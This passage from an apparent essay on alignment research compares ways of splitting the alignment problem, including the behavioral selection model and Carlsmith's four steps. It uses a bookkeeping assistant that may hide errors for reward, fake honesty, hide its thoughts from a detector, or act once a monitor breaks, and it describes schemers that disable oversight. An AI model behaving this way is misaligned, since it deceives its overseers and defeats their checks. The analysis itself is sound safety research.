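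Several kinds of motive would do well by this standard. A fitness-seeker wants reward, or influence in deployment, for its own sake. A schemer wants such influence as a means to some long-term goal, which could be almost anything. A kludge is a mixture of narrower aims that happened to work in training, such as special-casing tests and flattering the user. If one way of behaving earns the most reward, all three will behave that way in training. Their behavior diverges later, when the schemer may try to disable oversight and the kludge has no plan for doing anything so unfamiliar.

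For the bookkeeping assistant, the model predicts that training will work against honesty if reviewers catch fewer than one in five errors of a kind such as a wrong exchange rate. An honest assistant reports the error and loses 2 points, while a fitness-seeker hides it and loses half a point on average. If the developers plant the errors, and therefore catch every one, honesty is no longer at a disadvantage. But the fitness-seeker and the schemer then report every error too, so selection alone gives no reason to expect one motive over another.

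This is the model's main limitation as a guide to building safe systems. It shows when training would select against the motive the developers want, but even perfect reviewers are not enough to produce that motive. The result also depends on how readily the network develops each pattern to begin with, which the model leaves out. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* lists other omissions. The first, possibly the most important cause of AI motives according to the paper, is that AI systems may change what they want by reflecting on it. Another is culture, which shaped much of human motivation independently of selection in the ancestral environment. AI motives may evolve similarly once systems have better memory and more contact with one another. For example, an assistant in the accounts department that was honest when it left training might pick up different habits from the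 other assistants there.

### Carlsmith's four steps

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), starts from what developers can't test. He calls an input dangerous if it gives an AI a real option to do something catastrophic, such as escaping human control. The developers need to know that the AI will refuse, but they can't find out by giving it the option, because they might not survive being wrong. They have to train and test it on safe inputs and hope that its good behaviour carries over the first time. He divides this problem into four steps:

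1. Get the AI to follow instructions on safe inputs, and evaluate accurately whether it does.
2. Make sure it isn't faking this to mislead the developers.
3. Rule out any other reasons why it might behave differently on dangerous inputs.
4. Give it instructions that forbid catastrophic behaviour.

Carlsmith thinks the last step is comparatively easy, because most reasonable instructions already forbid sabotage or seizing power. He considers the second step the hardest. Accidentally rewarding some bad behaviour needn't lead to catastrophe, but an AI that is deliberately waiting for its chance leaves almost no room for error.

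In the bookkeeping case, ordinary accounts are safe inputs. A dangerous input might come when the same assistant maintains the software that monitors AI systems, breaks a monitor by mistake, and notices that nobody is watching it any more. The instruction to report mistakes already covers this case. The developers can check the assistant on invoices and payroll, try to establish that it isn't faking, and then study how its honesty carries over to tax returns.

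Carlsmith illustrates this kind of study with football fans. Suppose developers train an AI not to press a button that would give it more computing power, but it has never dealt with a fan of the Miami Dolphins. They can leave fans of other teams out of training and then test the AI with them. If it doesn't press the button, developers can reasonably expect the same with Dolphins fans. Carlsmith admits that the change to dangerous inputs may be unlike any change developers can test beforehand. To keep that change as small as possible, he would avoid making an AI more capable while also giving it dangerous options.

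As Carlsmith says, the steps would add up to a solution, but this is partly because the third step covers everything the others leave out. The third step also depends on the second, since developers learn little from studying how an AI generalizes if the AI is trying to mislead them. Carlsmith doesn't present the steps as a full plan. He thinks the first three need major scientific progress, and he hopes AI systems will help make much of it.

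He also distinguishes between training an AI against a detector and keeping the detector out of training, to be used only to check the result. This distinction applies to Byrnes's detector for concealed mistakes. If developers revise their methods until the AI passes the check, the second approach can also select for AIs that hide their thoughts better, but training against the detector does so much faster. The assistant's developers may therefore have to choose between using the detector to make the assistant honest and using it to find out whether the assistant is honest.

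### How the proposals compare

| Division | Separate work? | Adds up to the whole? | Matches something real? | Testable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer and inner alignment | Partly | Yes, by definition | The loss does; a single learned goal may not exist | Weakly, since good behaviour can have several motives |
| Chosen values, then training | Partly, since the values must be ones that training can produce | Yes, if the chosen values are good enough | Yes | By experiment, but only after training |
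| davidad: reward specification and adequate policy learning | On paper, but the score must include a model of the world | Yes, by proof | The policy does; the score is a definition | Only with a realistic formal model |
| Aligned-PAC: choosing requirements and generalizing across them | Largely | Only for requirements in the distribution | Partly, since designers choose the requirements | Yes, for a finished model |
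| Reward function design | Weakly, since the frames overlap | No | Yes, if brains and future AIs work as Byrnes thinks | Partly |
| Behavioral selection model | It is a method of prediction, not a set of tasks | No | Selection does; the types of motive are idealized | Partly, by comparing predictions with behaviour |
| Carlsmith: four steps | Partly, since the third step relies on the second | Yes, but one step includes whatever is left | Yes | On safe inputs only |

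None of these meets all four conditions. Aligned-PAC comes closest on testing because it leaves the choice of requirements to the designers. The implication about $J$ is the only complete argument that the parts are enough, but most of the difficulty is in its premises. Byrnes and the behavioral selection model explain more about how an AI might come to hide its mistakes, but neither offers a set of tasks that would be sufficient if completed.

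Developers could still use several of the proposals on the same assistant. They could use the selection model to recognize that their reviewers are discouraging honesty, and respond by planting mistakes. The test from Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua would suit Carlsmith's first step, because fresh examples are available for safe inputs, but it wouldn't help with his second step, because a schemer would pass it.

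Most of these alternatives also contain something like the split between outer and inner alignment. Choosing $J$, the requirements or the instructions resembles outer alignment, and getting a system to satisfy them in new situations resembles inner alignment. But a bookkeeping assistant could meet all these standards without having a high score as its goal, so Turner's argument that such a goal is anti-natural doesn't count against them.
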